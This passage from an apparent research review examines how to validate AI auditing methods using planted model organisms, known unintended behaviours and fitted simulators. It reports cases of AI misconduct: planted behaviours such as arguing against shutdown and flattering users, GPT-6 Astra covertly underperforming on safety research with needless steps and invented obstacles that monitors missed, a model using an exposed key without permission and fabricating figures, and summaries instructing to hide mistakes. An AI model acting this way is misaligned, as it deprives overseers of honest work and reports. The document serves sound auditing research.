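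They then ran nine of Pando's procedures on both versions and checked whether changes in the scores predicted changes in how well an agent recovered the rule. For the logit lens, the scores explained 25 per cent of the variation beyond what tree depth explained. A model whose general knowledge or chat quality improved by one standard deviation more than average tended to gain about a third of a standard deviation more in logit-lens success. Circuit tracing also showed a relationship, but leaving out a single model could remove it. For the other seven procedures, no relationship remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

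This result concerns differences among the retrained models. It does not show that retraining made the logit lens better on average.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-audited 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. Logit-lens success had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge and 0.61 with chat quality. Differences between the quirks could explain part of these correlations. Submarine models were by far the easiest to read with the logit lens, and the recipes applied to finished models needed fewer training examples for submarines than for cakes. If less training does less damage, the submarine models would have good general ability and also be easy to read, even if neither caused the other. Comparing recipes within one quirk would avoid this problem, but would leave at most seven models to compare.

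Their own models make a simple rule even less likely. They planted three biases in a Llama model that answers medical questions: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients and choosing low doses for Asian patients. Among models with the race bias, those with better medical accuracy tended to give a larger number of relevant words under the Jacobian lens (correlation +0.49). Among models with the gender or age bias, those with better chat quality tended to give fewer (−0.40 for gender, −0.49 for age).

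### Merging a planted model with its original

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to undo some of the damage after training. They average the weights of the planted and original models:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Merging the planted model's weights with the original's keeps a share q of the planted change. In one model with the age bias, the biased choice was about as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but fell below the study's threshold at 0.6 and lower. As q fell, medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 per cent of the original model's. Merged DPO models had the best combined scores for ability and naturalness for all three biases.

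Merging takes little compute, so benchmark builders could easily add merged versions of existing models. But the scores measure realism only indirectly, and Wang and colleagues warn that builders could optimise for them too closely. A model could pass every test and still have an unrealistic feature that none of the tests measures.

### Too easy or too hard to read?

The first three studies suggest that planting often makes behaviours artificially easy to find, but Wang and colleagues' logit lens results suggest that crude planting can also make them harder to find. Both can be true. Narrow training can add a trace of the training topic everywhere, which helps methods that look for changes from the original model. It can also damage the model's ordinary representations, which hurts methods that read what the model is computing as it makes a decision.

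The set-ups fit this explanation. Minder and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations and used text unrelated to the planted behaviour. In the Pando tests, the logit lens reads the planted model's own activations while it decides whether to buy a car, with nothing subtracted. Szablewski and colleagues also found that, for the planted behaviour about Italian food, activation oracles scored very differently across recipes when they read differences from an earlier version of the model, but about the same when they read the planted model alone. Much of the recipe's effect seems to lie in how the planted model's activations differ from the earlier version's.

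The evidence for the first effect is stronger because Minder and colleagues removed the trace and measured what happened. The link between general ability and the logit lens is only a correlation, and similar correlations changed direction in the medical models. Tests on planted models therefore probably overestimate the sensitivity of methods that compare a narrowly trained model with its original. For other methods, even the direction of the error is unclear.

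The advice about unrelated data also conflicts because the models were trained differently to begin with. Minder and colleagues started with 40,000 documents on one topic, which left a strong trace for the unrelated text to dilute. The medical models learned only to choose an answer to a multiple-choice question. Even without unrelated data, almost none of the words read from their activation differences concerned the bias, so there was no strong trace for chat data to dilute. Mixing in chat data did add its own style. The share of reasoning laid out as bullet points rose from 1.5 per cent in the original model to 11.1 per cent, and natural reasoning scores fell in all six comparisons.

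The choice of data to mix in also matters. In three Pando models trained partly on web text, chat quality was about 37 per cent below the original's. Web text can dilute a topic, but it also teaches a chat model to write like a web page. A builder could measure the trace first and add unrelated data only if there is one. Replies written by the original model might be the safest choice, since they would be least likely to introduce a new style.

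An experiment could separate the two effects by varying each independently in copies of one planted model. In some copies, researchers would remove the component of the activations along the trace, as Minder and colleagues did. In others, they would lower general ability by further training on material unrelated to the quirk. They would keep the quirk equally frequent in all copies and run each method on each copy's own activations and on their difference from the original model's. If a method's score collapsed when the trace was removed, the method had relied on the trace. If the logit lens got worse in the copies with lower general ability, that ability would be a cause of its success, not just a correlate.

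### The recipe as a source of variance

A sensitivity measured on one recipe covers only one of the recipes the builder might have used, and the usual standard error does not include the variation between recipes. For submarine models trained on plain transcripts, the logit lens scored 69 per cent, with a standard error of 6 points. Across all five recipes in the table, the average is 24 per cent and the standard deviation between recipes is 26 points.

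More runs on the same recipe do not help with this. If a benchmark uses k recipes and n runs for each, the variance of its average score is approximately

σᵣ²/k + σ²/(kn)

where σᵣ is the standard deviation between recipes and σ the standard deviation between runs on one recipe. Suppose a method's success rate varies by 20 percentage points between recipes and averages about 50 per cent, so that single runs vary by about 50 points. With 240 runs on one recipe, the standard error is about 20 points. With 40 runs on each of six recipes, it is about 9, for the same number of runs. The formula treats the recipes as a random sample of those that matter, which no existing benchmark can guarantee.

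The training recipe can also affect comparisons between methods. A recipe that raises every method's score equally doesn't change the differences between their scores, but one that favours only methods with access to the original model does. A benchmark should report each method's score for every recipe, the spread between recipes, and how often each model showed its quirk.

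## Do results on planted behaviours carry over to behaviours nobody planted?

A benchmark that uses several training recipes depends less on any one of them, but every recipe still plants a behaviour on purpose. Auditors mostly want to find unintended behaviours, which arise while a developer is training a model for something else. To check whether a method's success on planted behaviours carries over to these, researchers have to test it on unintended behaviours that someone has already confirmed in another way.

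The obvious test cases are behaviours that people noticed in released models and documented. For methods that look for features, researchers can also use tasks such as board games, where a program can compute from the rules what a network should track. Without such cases, researchers can link a testbed to ordinary models only by showing that the two are similar, as when SynthSAEBench reproduced patterns already seen in language models.

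AuditBench's best tool has a sensitivity of 58 per cent. For a precise comparison, researchers would need almost 100 unintended behaviours to measure a similar sensitivity to within 10 percentage points.

### Training a small share of the weights

Kane and colleagues also tried the method that had told their five planted models from their partners on unintended behaviours. The method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, measures how easily a model learns a behaviour that it may already have:

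1. Collect a few hundred examples in which an assistant openly shows the suspected behaviour.
2. Fine-tune the model on them, usually for 100 steps, but change only a random share p of its adjustable weights.
3. Have a language model score the replies to new prompts for the behaviour.
4. Repeat with other values of p, including all the weights, and with controls.

They then calculate

R(p) = e(p) / e(1)

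where e(p) is the score after training a share p of the weights and e(1) is the score after training all of them. Dividing by e(1) allows for behaviours that a model struggles to learn even when every weight can change.

The idea is that a model with a hidden behaviour can already produce it and needs only a small change to do so more widely. A model without the behaviour needs a bigger change, so the two models differ most at intermediate values of p.

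In the five planted models, the hidden behaviours were agreeing with bad arguments, ignoring risks, leaving tasks unfinished, arguing against shutting down an AI system and recommending short-term pleasures. For most of these behaviours, the gap between the planted model and its partner was widest when 3 to 10 per cent of the weights could change. For unfinished tasks, it was widest at 10 to 50 per cent. Auditors don't know the best share of weights in advance, so they have to try several.

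The models in each pair differ in more than the hidden behaviour, since each planted model trained on about 7,200 examples and each partner on about 3,600. The researchers also used fine-tuning both to plant the behaviours and to look for them, and a behaviour that came from a developer's main training might not respond in the same way.

Before using AuditBench models, Kane and colleagues checked that the planted behaviours were present. They tested 13 models built on Qwen3-14B against two criteria fixed in advance. On prompts meant to bring out its behaviour, a model had to show it more than half the time, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between its rate and ordinary Qwen3-14B's had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 passed. The six that failed included models trained to flatter users, agree with their mistakes, promote themselves and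 quietly favour Russian interests.

A model can fail the check even if the planting worked. If ordinary Qwen3-14B flattered users in 60 per cent of replies and the planted model in 75 per cent, the planted model would fail the second criterion. The prompts may also have been poor at bringing out some behaviours. Still, the result is a reason to check a benchmark's labels before relying on them. If the six behaviours really were absent, an audit that found all seven behaviours that were present would have an apparent sensitivity of only 7/13, or 54 per cent.

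Limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished all seven remaining models from Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10 to 20 per cent of the adjustable weights could change. For a model that writes code to fit the test cases, the training examples showed a related behaviour, recommending a forbidden archive of answers to a puzzle. Seven successes in seven tries rule out a success rate below about 65 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, but only for behaviours as obvious as these. The check had removed the fainter behaviours, which an auditor is more likely to miss.

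### Two behaviours from ordinary training

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders found in *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Kane and colleagues trained it on 450 distressed replies to puzzles, and did the same with Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, two models of similar size that do not show this behaviour. Using 15 to 25 per cent of the adjustable weights produced as much apparent distress in Gemma as using all of them, but this was not true of the other two models.

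The researchers also kept the model the same and changed the behaviour. They trained Gemma to answer in Greek and to mention birds in almost every sentence, two habits they had no reason to expect from it.

Results for another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, could be compared with an independent record. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) had used an automated search for prompts that make models behave strangely. The search found prompts that led Qwen to claim falsely that it had run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. The table shows R when 5 per cent of the adjustable weights could change. Scores run from 0 to 100.

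| Model and behaviour | Earlier evidence | Score before training | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: distress | Seen in long conversations | 15 | 0.89 |
| Gemma: answering in Greek | None | 0 | 0.00 |
| Gemma: mentioning birds | None | 0 | 0.00 |
| Qwen: false claims of running code | Found by search | at most 1 | 0.64 |
| Qwen: lashing out | Not found in about 1,000,000 attempts | at most 1 | 0.00 |
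| Qwen: recommending hard drugs | Not found in about 920,000 attempts | at most 1 | 0.00 |

Gemma's R of 0.89 partly reflects its distress score before training. It scored 15 before any training and 39 after training all the weights, so R would have been 15/39, or 0.38, even if the training that produced the numerator had no effect. Subtracting the starting score from the numerator and denominator gives (35 − 15)/(39 − 15), or 0.83, so R remains high after the correction. R also depends on when training stops. With all the weights trained, Gemma's score peaked at 61 after 20 steps and then fell to 39. Measured against the peak, the corrected R is 0.43, still well above the zero for Greek and birds.

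The Gemma comparisons have another possible explanation. Distress may be easier for any model to learn than answering in Greek, and Gemma may learn most things from fewer weights than Qwen or OLMo. Together, these differences could produce both results even if Gemma had no special tendency towards distress. Training Qwen and OLMo on Greek and birds as well would test this. The five planted models provide better evidence here because Kane and colleagues trained each of them on all five behaviours.

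The Qwen result avoids the head start, but its two control behaviours are abusing users and recommending drugs. Developers probably train models much harder against these than against claiming to have run code, so Qwen may resist learning them more than it would resist learning most behaviours it doesn't have. A closer control would be another kind of false claim that a similar search had failed to find.

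Two successes in two tries rule out only success rates below about 22 per cent. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established the method's false positive or false negative rate. Their control models and behaviours are clean as far as anyone knows, but a control could have an unnoticed behaviour, which would narrow the gap and make the method look worse than it is.

They have also not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor would have to suspect a behaviour before testing for it, and would not learn what triggers it. The compute needed grows with the number of suspected behaviours. A training run for the Gemma experiments took about one GPU-hour, so testing 100 behaviours with seven shares of the weights each would take about 700 GPU-hours, not counting controls.

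### Board games and a grammar task

Because limited-parameter fine-tuning is a test for behaviours, it can't show whether an SAE has found the right features in an ordinarily trained network. In 2024, researchers worked on that problem using tasks whose contents they could label exactly.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The rules determine the position after every move, so a program can label each point in a game with facts such as "there is a knight on F3". The researchers scored SAEs using these labels. They also introduced a way of training SAEs that improved both these scores and older ones that needed no labels.

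The labels describe the board correctly, but a network may organise the same information differently. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that an Othello network tracked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. Because the players take turns, a latent that perfectly detects "this disc belongs to the player about to move" would agree with the label "this disc is black" only about half the time, and so would look useless if scored against colour labels.

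Makelov and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, checked that their labels suited the network before using them to judge SAEs. Their task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three facts describe each sentence: the name of the recipient, the name of the giver and which name comes first. The researchers built a *supervised feature dictionary*, with one vector for each possible value of each fact, and approximated the network's activations as

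a ≈ b + u(recipient) + v(giver) + w(order)

where b is a fixed offset. The three vectors approximated the activations well, and replacing one of them changed one fact precisely. The network's activations therefore do have a simple description in these terms, and if an SAE fails to find any good description, the fault lies with the SAE.

An SAE could find a good description of the network that differs from the one in the answer key. For example, a latent for "Mary comes first" would combine a name with the word order. It would score lower against a key that lists the two separately, though it might be just as useful for explaining what the network does.

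Both tests also cover only part of what a network represents. A chess network may represent threats or plans that nobody has labelled, so researchers can count the labelled features an SAE misses but cannot assume its other latents are errors. SynthSAEBench later supplied a complete list of features, but it does not use a real network. Researchers still use the games, and *From States to Dynamics* (2026) is about detecting rule violations in OthelloGPT, a network trained on Othello moves. Illegal moves could be useful for testing audits, because nobody plants them and a program can identify every one.

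### A gap between matched tasks

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra was doing poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project on measuring sabotage by models stalled for days until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published its investigation in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

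*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI tested the suspicion with pairs of coding tasks made from the same code. The two versions differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which presented the work either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety versions and about 16 per cent in the capability versions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

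This is a paired control that pairs tasks instead of models. The code is the same in both versions, so its difficulty cancels out. IT之家 reports that the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during Astra's reinforcement learning, so earlier versions of the model could also be compared with the final one, although they would differ from it in many other ways.

The gap fell to 5 points when the researchers excluded sessions in which Astra openly refused, and to 4.7 when they also excluded those in which its reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when they excluded every session whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the poor work but doesn't show that they caused it, because excluding those sessions probably also removed the most sensitive tasks, and Astra might have done worse on those for another reason. OpenAI considers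 excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a strategy to hold back safety research.

OpenAI's monitors had not flagged most of the original sessions as misaligned, so the case is a known failure of those monitors. The case is harder to use for scoring a new monitor, because the matched tasks show that Astra does worse on average but not which sessions it held back in. The tasks can still test whether an auditing method distinguishes Astra from Sol, which are in effect one model with the behaviour and one without.

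### Making a test set from known cases

Whether there are enough unintended behaviours for a test set depends on what counts as one. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) invited the public to submit clear examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals, and gave awards to nine of the 295 submissions. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published six incidents, including one in which a model used an exposed access key without permission and later made up the figures it had failed to find.

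Strange but less serious behaviours are much more plentiful. Chowdhury and colleagues elicited more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour with their automated search. A public list called *Rare LLM behaviours* includes the tendency of several GPT-5 models to mention goblins and gremlins. Its founder hopes to turn the list into an evaluation so that others can reproduce the behaviours.

A larger collection would not solve the main problem, which is that the collection includes only cases that some method has already found. Suppose a set of models has 100 unintended behaviours, and 50 of them appear in chat if someone tries the right prompt. A chat-based tool finds 40 of those 50 and none of the others. A white-box tool finds 20 from each group of 50. Both tools have a sensitivity of 40 per cent.

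Suppose researchers build a test set from the 40 behaviours that the chat tool found. A second chat tool, just as good as the first but with independent hits and misses, would find about 32 of them (80 per cent). The white-box tool would find about 16 (40 per cent). The test would make the second chat tool look twice as good as the white-box tool, although the two are equally sensitive.

Scoring each method on cases that a very different method found can reduce this error. In the example, 20 of the 40 behaviours the white-box tool finds appear in chat. A chat tool would find about 16 of those 20, so it would score 16 out of 40, which is the correct 40 per cent. The estimate is correct only because the white-box tool works equally well on behaviours that appear in chat and those that don't. If both tools tended to miss the same behaviours, each would still score too high on the behaviours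 the other found.

Limited-parameter fine-tuning works very differently from the conversations and prompt searches that uncovered the Gemma and Qwen behaviours, so those two tests are less circular than they might have been. But prompts can elicit both behaviours, and the method would be most valuable for behaviours that a prompt search misses. For those, the Qwen comparison provides no known answer to check the method against. If the method had indicated a tendency to lash out, nobody could have said whether this was a false positive or a real tendency that a million attempts had missed.

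Known cases are also weak evidence of how common a behaviour is. OpenAI warned that the six safety incidents it disclosed do not show how often such behaviour occurs, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. In one incident, models in training wrote summaries of their own work that included instructions to hide mistakes. OpenAI detected this in 2.15 per cent of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training and 0.27 per cent of those from GPT-6 Astra's. Astra may have done it less often, or its instructions may have been harder to detect.

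User complaints are another source of cases, and they don't require anyone to search for prompts. OpenAI uses AI systems to review conversations, and found that those in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. A test set built this way would favour behaviours that annoy people, and would probably contain few examples of flattery, which may improve a user's mood.

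Published cases also become easier because an AI investigator may have read about them during training. It could guess that Gemma shows distress, for example, without examining the model. To prevent this, researchers could run their methods on each new model at its release, store the results and score them as people document the model's behaviours. Nobody could then adjust a method to fit a known case. The behaviours discovered later would still favour some methods over others, so researchers should record how each one was found and report scores separately for each means of discovery.

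## What can a simulator certify when it was itself fitted to data?

Researchers have confirmed too few unintended behaviours to validate methods without simulators, and many fit their simulators to real data to make them more realistic. Fitting adds realistic correlations and noise, but it can also copy an estimator's mistake into the simulator's ground truth, so the estimator passes the test despite the mistake.

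### How researchers fit simulators

The simplest fitted simulator is a formula whose parameters come from real data. In the judge example, the analyst could estimate the correlation between length and quality instead of assuming 0.3.

*Plasmode* simulation keeps part of the real data. Shaw, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies*, trace the word to a 1967 article by Cattell and Jaspers. A medical researcher might resample real patients, keeping their ages and diagnoses, and generate only the outcomes from a formula with a chosen treatment effect. *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* (2023) explains that outcomes come from a formula in both plasmode and parametric simulation, and that only the patients' characteristics are more realistic in a plasmode.

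*Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (2023) warns that artificial outcomes can remove real associations from the data. This could easily happen in the judge example. Suppose the analyst keeps the real answers with their lengths and human ratings, but replaces the judge's scores with new ones generated from the ratings and random noise, with no effect of length. The regression returns an average weight on length of zero and seems to pass. But the new scores depend on the ratings themselves rather than on the quality that the ratings imperfectly measure, so the simulation leaves out the rating error that caused the false weight of 0.065.

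A third approach trains a generative neural network to produce records that resemble the real ones. *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues, 2024) studies such data as a way to protect privacy. A network trained for overall fit can still get particular quantities wrong, even an average. Decruyenaere and colleagues correct the average by generating a very large sample, comparing its mean with the real data's mean and shifting every generated value by the difference. A regression slope needs a separate correction, so a researcher has to know beforehand which quantity matters.

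### A test that certifies the wrong answer

Setting a fitted bias term to zero removes only the bias that the term represents. Suppose x is an answer's length in standard deviations from the average, with a symmetric distribution, and a judge's real scores follow

θ + b₁x + b₂x²

plus chance. The analyst wants θ, the score of an answer of average length, which is 0.50. The curvature b₂ is 0.08, so unusually short and unusually long answers both score a little higher than a straight line would predict.

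The analyst fits a straight line anyway. Because x is symmetric about zero, the curvature doesn't change the slope, but it raises the whole line by b₂ times the average of x². That average is 1, so the line gives a score of 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58 at x = 0.

To test the straight-line fit, the analyst builds a simulator from the fitted line and sets its slope to zero. Every simulated score is then 0.58 plus random noise, so the analyst records 0.58 as the true value. The fit recovers this value with a mean error of zero and the right coverage. But the method is off by 0.08 on the real data, and more simulated runs would only make the analyst more confident in it.

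The simulator has no curvature term, so the analyst had nothing to set to zero. The fit had already moved the curvature's effect into the constant, and a general check of fit might not reveal this. If x is normally distributed and chance variation in the scores has a variance of 1, the curvature adds only 0.08² × 2 = 0.0128 to that variance, or about 1 per cent.

### The gap between simulated and real error

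Let T be the estimator's answer, P the process that produced the real data and Q the simulator. Each process has its own true value, θ_P or θ_Q, and its own average answer, E_P(T) or E_Q(T). The error on real data is then

E_P(T) − θ_P = [E_Q(T) − θ_Q] + [E_P(T) − E_Q(T)] + [θ_Q − θ_P]

The simulation measures the first bracket. The second is the difference between the average answers on real and simulated data, and the third is the difference between the two true values. Together, the second and third make up the gap due to the simulator. In the straight-line example, the equation is 0.08 = 0 + 0 + 0.08. The estimator gives the same average answer on both kinds of data, so the whole error comes from the difference between the simulator's true value and the real one.

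For an estimate that always lies between two limits, there is a bound on the difference in average answers:

|E_P(T) − E_Q(T)| ≤ range × d

Here d is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under Q. P and Q have to be distributions over whole data sets, because the estimator uses a whole data set.

A small distance between real and simulated records can become a large distance between whole data sets, depending on how the records differ. *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) gives two examples in which a data set has n independent records and the distance per record is 1/n. If n is 1,000, the distance per record is 0.001. In the first example, an event happens in one real record in 1,000 but never in the simulator. About 63 per cent of real data sets then contain the event at least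 once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so the distance between whole data sets is about 0.63. In the second example, an event happens in 50.05 per cent of real records and 49.95 per cent of simulated ones, and the distance between whole data sets is at most 1/√1000, or about 0.032.

Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* that if someone is equally likely to receive real or simulated data, their best possible chance of guessing which it is equals ½(1 + d), where d is the distance. With a single record, that chance is 50.05 per cent in both examples. With all 1,000 records, it is 82 per cent in the first example and at most 51.6 per cent in the second. A simulator that looks nearly perfect record by record may therefore be easy to recognise from a full data set.

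For an estimate between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.63 allows a difference of up to 0.63, so the bound guarantees very little. For many estimators, the difference will be much smaller. In the first example, the average frequency of the event differs by only 0.001 between real and simulated data. But an audit that flags a model if any of 1,000 transcripts contains the event would flag it 63 per cent of the time on real data and never in the simulation. Events missing from a simulator are a particular concern for auditors because they often look for rare behaviours.

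Even a distance of zero would not show that the simulator's ground truth is correct, because the distance only compares data. Setting a bias to zero also deliberately makes the simulated data less like the real data. *Improving Generative Methods for Causal Evaluation via Simulation-Based Inference* (Amaranath, Muralikrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for generators of data about treatments. If the real data determine the size of the treatment effect, a generator that fixes any other size cannot reproduce their distribution. Otherwise, several sizes may fit equally well, and realism can't show which is right. The researcher therefore has to compare the simulator with real data before removing the fitted bias, and then assume that setting it to zero changes nothing else.

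### The inverse crime

Physicists often have to work backwards from a measurement to its cause, such as from an echo to the shape of the object that produced it. They call it an *inverse crime* to use the same model, or nearly the same one, both to produce synthetic data and to analyse them. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) credits the term to Colton and Kress, who warned that the practice makes the problem trivially easy.

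Wirgin disagrees that the same-model test is always trivial. In one example, a flat mirror reflects a wave of a single frequency, and the task is to find the mirror's position. Even with a perfect model and no noise, infinitely many evenly spaced positions fit the measurement. Repeating the measurement at other frequencies can remove the false positions, because only the true one fits at every frequency. The same-model test is useful here because it shows that a single-frequency measurement is inadequate, a problem that a better model could not fix.

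Researchers in electrical impedance tomography, which images the inside of an object from electrical measurements at its surface, use the same-model test as a first check of their programs. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* recommends following it with data from an independent model or, at least, from a much finer grid. For reconstructing asteroid shapes, *Asteroid models from generalised projections* (2020) sets a stricter standard, under which the test data should also differ in their noise, in how the surface scatters light and in how the program represents the shape.

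By that standard, a check of *AdjointFlow* (2026), a method for problems such as seismic imaging, was fairly mild. Its developers trained it on data from one numerical scheme and tested it on data from a less accurate version of that scheme, so both datasets approximated the same physics. For seismic imaging, the change made almost no difference, which shows that the method had not merely learned the first scheme's rounding and approximation errors.

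The actuarial paper *Ersatz Model Tests* (Jarvis, Sharpe and Smith, 2016) calls a test a *consistency test* if the simulator satisfies the method's assumptions, and a *robustness test* if it breaks them. In one example, an insurer uses ten years of claims to estimate a loss that next year's claims should exceed with a probability of 1 per cent. One Bayesian method achieved exactly 1 per cent when the claims followed the exponential distribution it was derived from. When the claims came from a distribution with more extreme losses, the probability was 2 per cent, twice what an insurer that had run only the consistency test would have expected.

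### Choosing an estimator by simulation

Economists have tested whether they can use a simulator fitted to a data set to choose an estimator for that data set. In *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2018) used data on a 1970s American job-training programme that admitted people by lottery. The lottery gave them a good estimate of the programme's true effect on earnings. They then replaced the people who lost the lottery with people from a national survey, and tried to recover the effect with seven estimators.

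Advani and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from these data and built two simulators from each sample. The *placebo* simulator labels some untrained people as trained, so the true effect is exactly zero. The *structured* simulator estimates a formula for each characteristic and for earnings, then uses those formulas to generate every person in the simulated data. For comparison, they used an ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data without changing them.

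The table shows how much worse the chosen estimator was, on average, than the best of the seven. A value of 1 matches choosing at random, and 0 would mean always choosing the best. In the second version of the data, the "trained" people were lottery losers who received no training, so the true effect was exactly zero. In the third, the researchers built the data so that the estimators' main assumption held.

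| Version of the data | Goal | Placebo | Structured | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Least bias | 2.59 | 3.18 | 0.85 |
| Trained people | Least mean squared error | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Lottery losers | Least bias | 1.59 | 2.19 | 0.55 |
| Lottery losers | Least mean squared error | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Constructed data | Least bias | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.86 |
| Constructed data | Least mean squared error | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

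Neither simulator was better than chance at finding the least biased estimator, and in the first two versions both were much worse than chance. They did well on mean squared error because most of the differences in that error came from the estimates' spread, which the simulators reproduced. In the first two versions, the bootstrap did better on both goals.

A simpler experiment by Advani and colleagues shows how fitting can hide a bias. In their artificial data, a treatment's effect varied with people's characteristics, so a linear regression that assumed a constant effect was biased. Neither simulator reproduced the variation, and the regression looked unbiased in both. Comparing two estimators with the placebo simulator identified the better one for only 2.3 per cent of data sets, and with the structured simulator for 0.2 per cent. The missing variation corresponds to the missing curvature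 in the judge's scores.

A fitted simulator is therefore better evidence about an estimator's spread than about its bias, though it can get the spread wrong too. In another experiment, outcomes varied more among treated people than among untreated people. Neither simulator reproduced this difference, and their results identified the better estimator for only 1.9 and 3.0 per cent of data sets. When the variation was equal in both groups, the figures were 97.6 and 100 per cent.

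### Testbeds for interpretability and auditing

SynthSAEBench is a consistency test for SAEs because its features are fixed directions, as SAEs assume. Estimating its other settings from a language model would make it more realistic, but the only practical way to do that is with an SAE or a similar tool, whose mistakes the simulator could then reproduce.

In the earlier example with two features and one latent, the SAE learned a mixture of the two features that had a cosine of 0.85 with the main one. Suppose researchers plant that mixture in a new simulator as the only true feature. All the simulated activations lie along the mixed direction, so another SAE with one latent recovers it with a cosine of 1. This second SAE gets a perfect score for a direction that is still wrong for the original data. Testing a different SAE design would help only if it made different mistakes from the first.

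A model organism is fitted through training, which determines its behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. It can therefore be used to measure how often an auditor correctly reports flattery, but not to check the auditor's claims about which features cause it.

Even for behaviour, the success rate may not carry over to models in which nobody planted the behaviour. The training recipe alone changed one method's score by a factor of 20. A gap of this kind belongs to the second bracket in the equation, the difference in average answers, and knowing the planted behaviour exactly would not reduce it.

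### Do failures teach more than passes?

A pass on simulated data is weak evidence and a failure strong evidence only if the simulator is at least as easy as reality in every way that affects the method. The same condition applies to SynthSAEBench. If the simulator is harder, a pass can be the more informative result.

The table illustrates this with invented pass rates. Half of the methods are good, meaning they would work on real data, and half are bad. The last two columns give the chance that a method is good given its result.

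| Simulator | Good methods that pass | Bad methods that pass | Chance of being good after a pass | Chance of being good after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier than reality | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
| Harder than reality | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |
| Hard in an unrelated way | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Failing the easy simulator nearly rules a method out, but passing it raises the chance that the method is good only from 50 to 62 per cent. Passing the hard simulator is strong evidence that a method is good, but a method that fails it still has a 38 per cent chance of being good. If a simulator's difficulty has nothing to do with real data, neither passing nor failing is informative.

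Shaw and colleagues found a case of the last kind in a popular plasmode design. It resamples each real patient together with the treatment that patient received, and generates only the outcome. Every copy of a patient therefore has the same treatment, although the real patient could have received either one. Estimators that weight patients by their probability of receiving each treatment need both treatments to be possible for every kind of patient. The resampling breaks this assumption, which the real data satisfied.

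In one test with 1,000 patients, the weighting estimator appeared to underestimate the treatment effect by 7.3 per cent, but the error was only 0.2 per cent when the simulator drew a new treatment for each resampled patient. With a rare outcome and 10,000 patients, the error was 9.4 per cent without redrawing treatments and about 0.05 per cent with it. A larger source data set does not solve the problem in general, because the false bias shrinks no faster than the standard error. A correct outcome regression did well under both designs, so a researcher who used the first design would have wrongly preferred regression to weighting, which is equally sound. The false bias was smaller in simulations based on real health records. In a version with a 5 per cent outcome rate, the weighting estimator's error was 1.2 per cent without redrawing and 0.2 per cent with it.

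Some failures are unavoidable. In the insurance example, the simplest method fits an exponential distribution by using the average claim as its mean. Its estimate of the loss with a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded is correct on average, but next year's claims exceed the estimate 2.3 per cent of the time. Claims exceed the Bayesian method's estimate exactly 1 per cent of the time, because that estimate is about 27 per cent too high on average. An overestimate reduces the chance of being exceeded by less than an underestimate of the same size increases it, so no uncertain estimate can pass both tests here. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the choice between them should depend on what the model is for. Before treating a failure as a fault, a researcher should check whether any method could have passed.

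Better SAE designs succeeded on the planted features, so the standard designs' failure was avoidable. But even an avoidable failure might never occur on a language model if something like the small gradients in InterpBench's networks caused it.

### Varying the simulator

Jarvis and colleagues recommend testing a method on many simulators, because an analyst never knows which process produced real data. In the straight-line example, the analyst could add a curvature term to the simulator and try values from −0.10 to 0.10. The method's error would equal the curvature each time, so the analyst would learn that the answer could be off by up to 0.10 in either direction. Testing on multiple simulators also revealed SCR's instability across generators.

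Varying a simulator covers only the departures someone thought to include. The mathematics does not determine how extreme the simulators should be, and Jarvis and colleagues regard this as a social decision. An organisation can therefore choose a range in which its own method passes.

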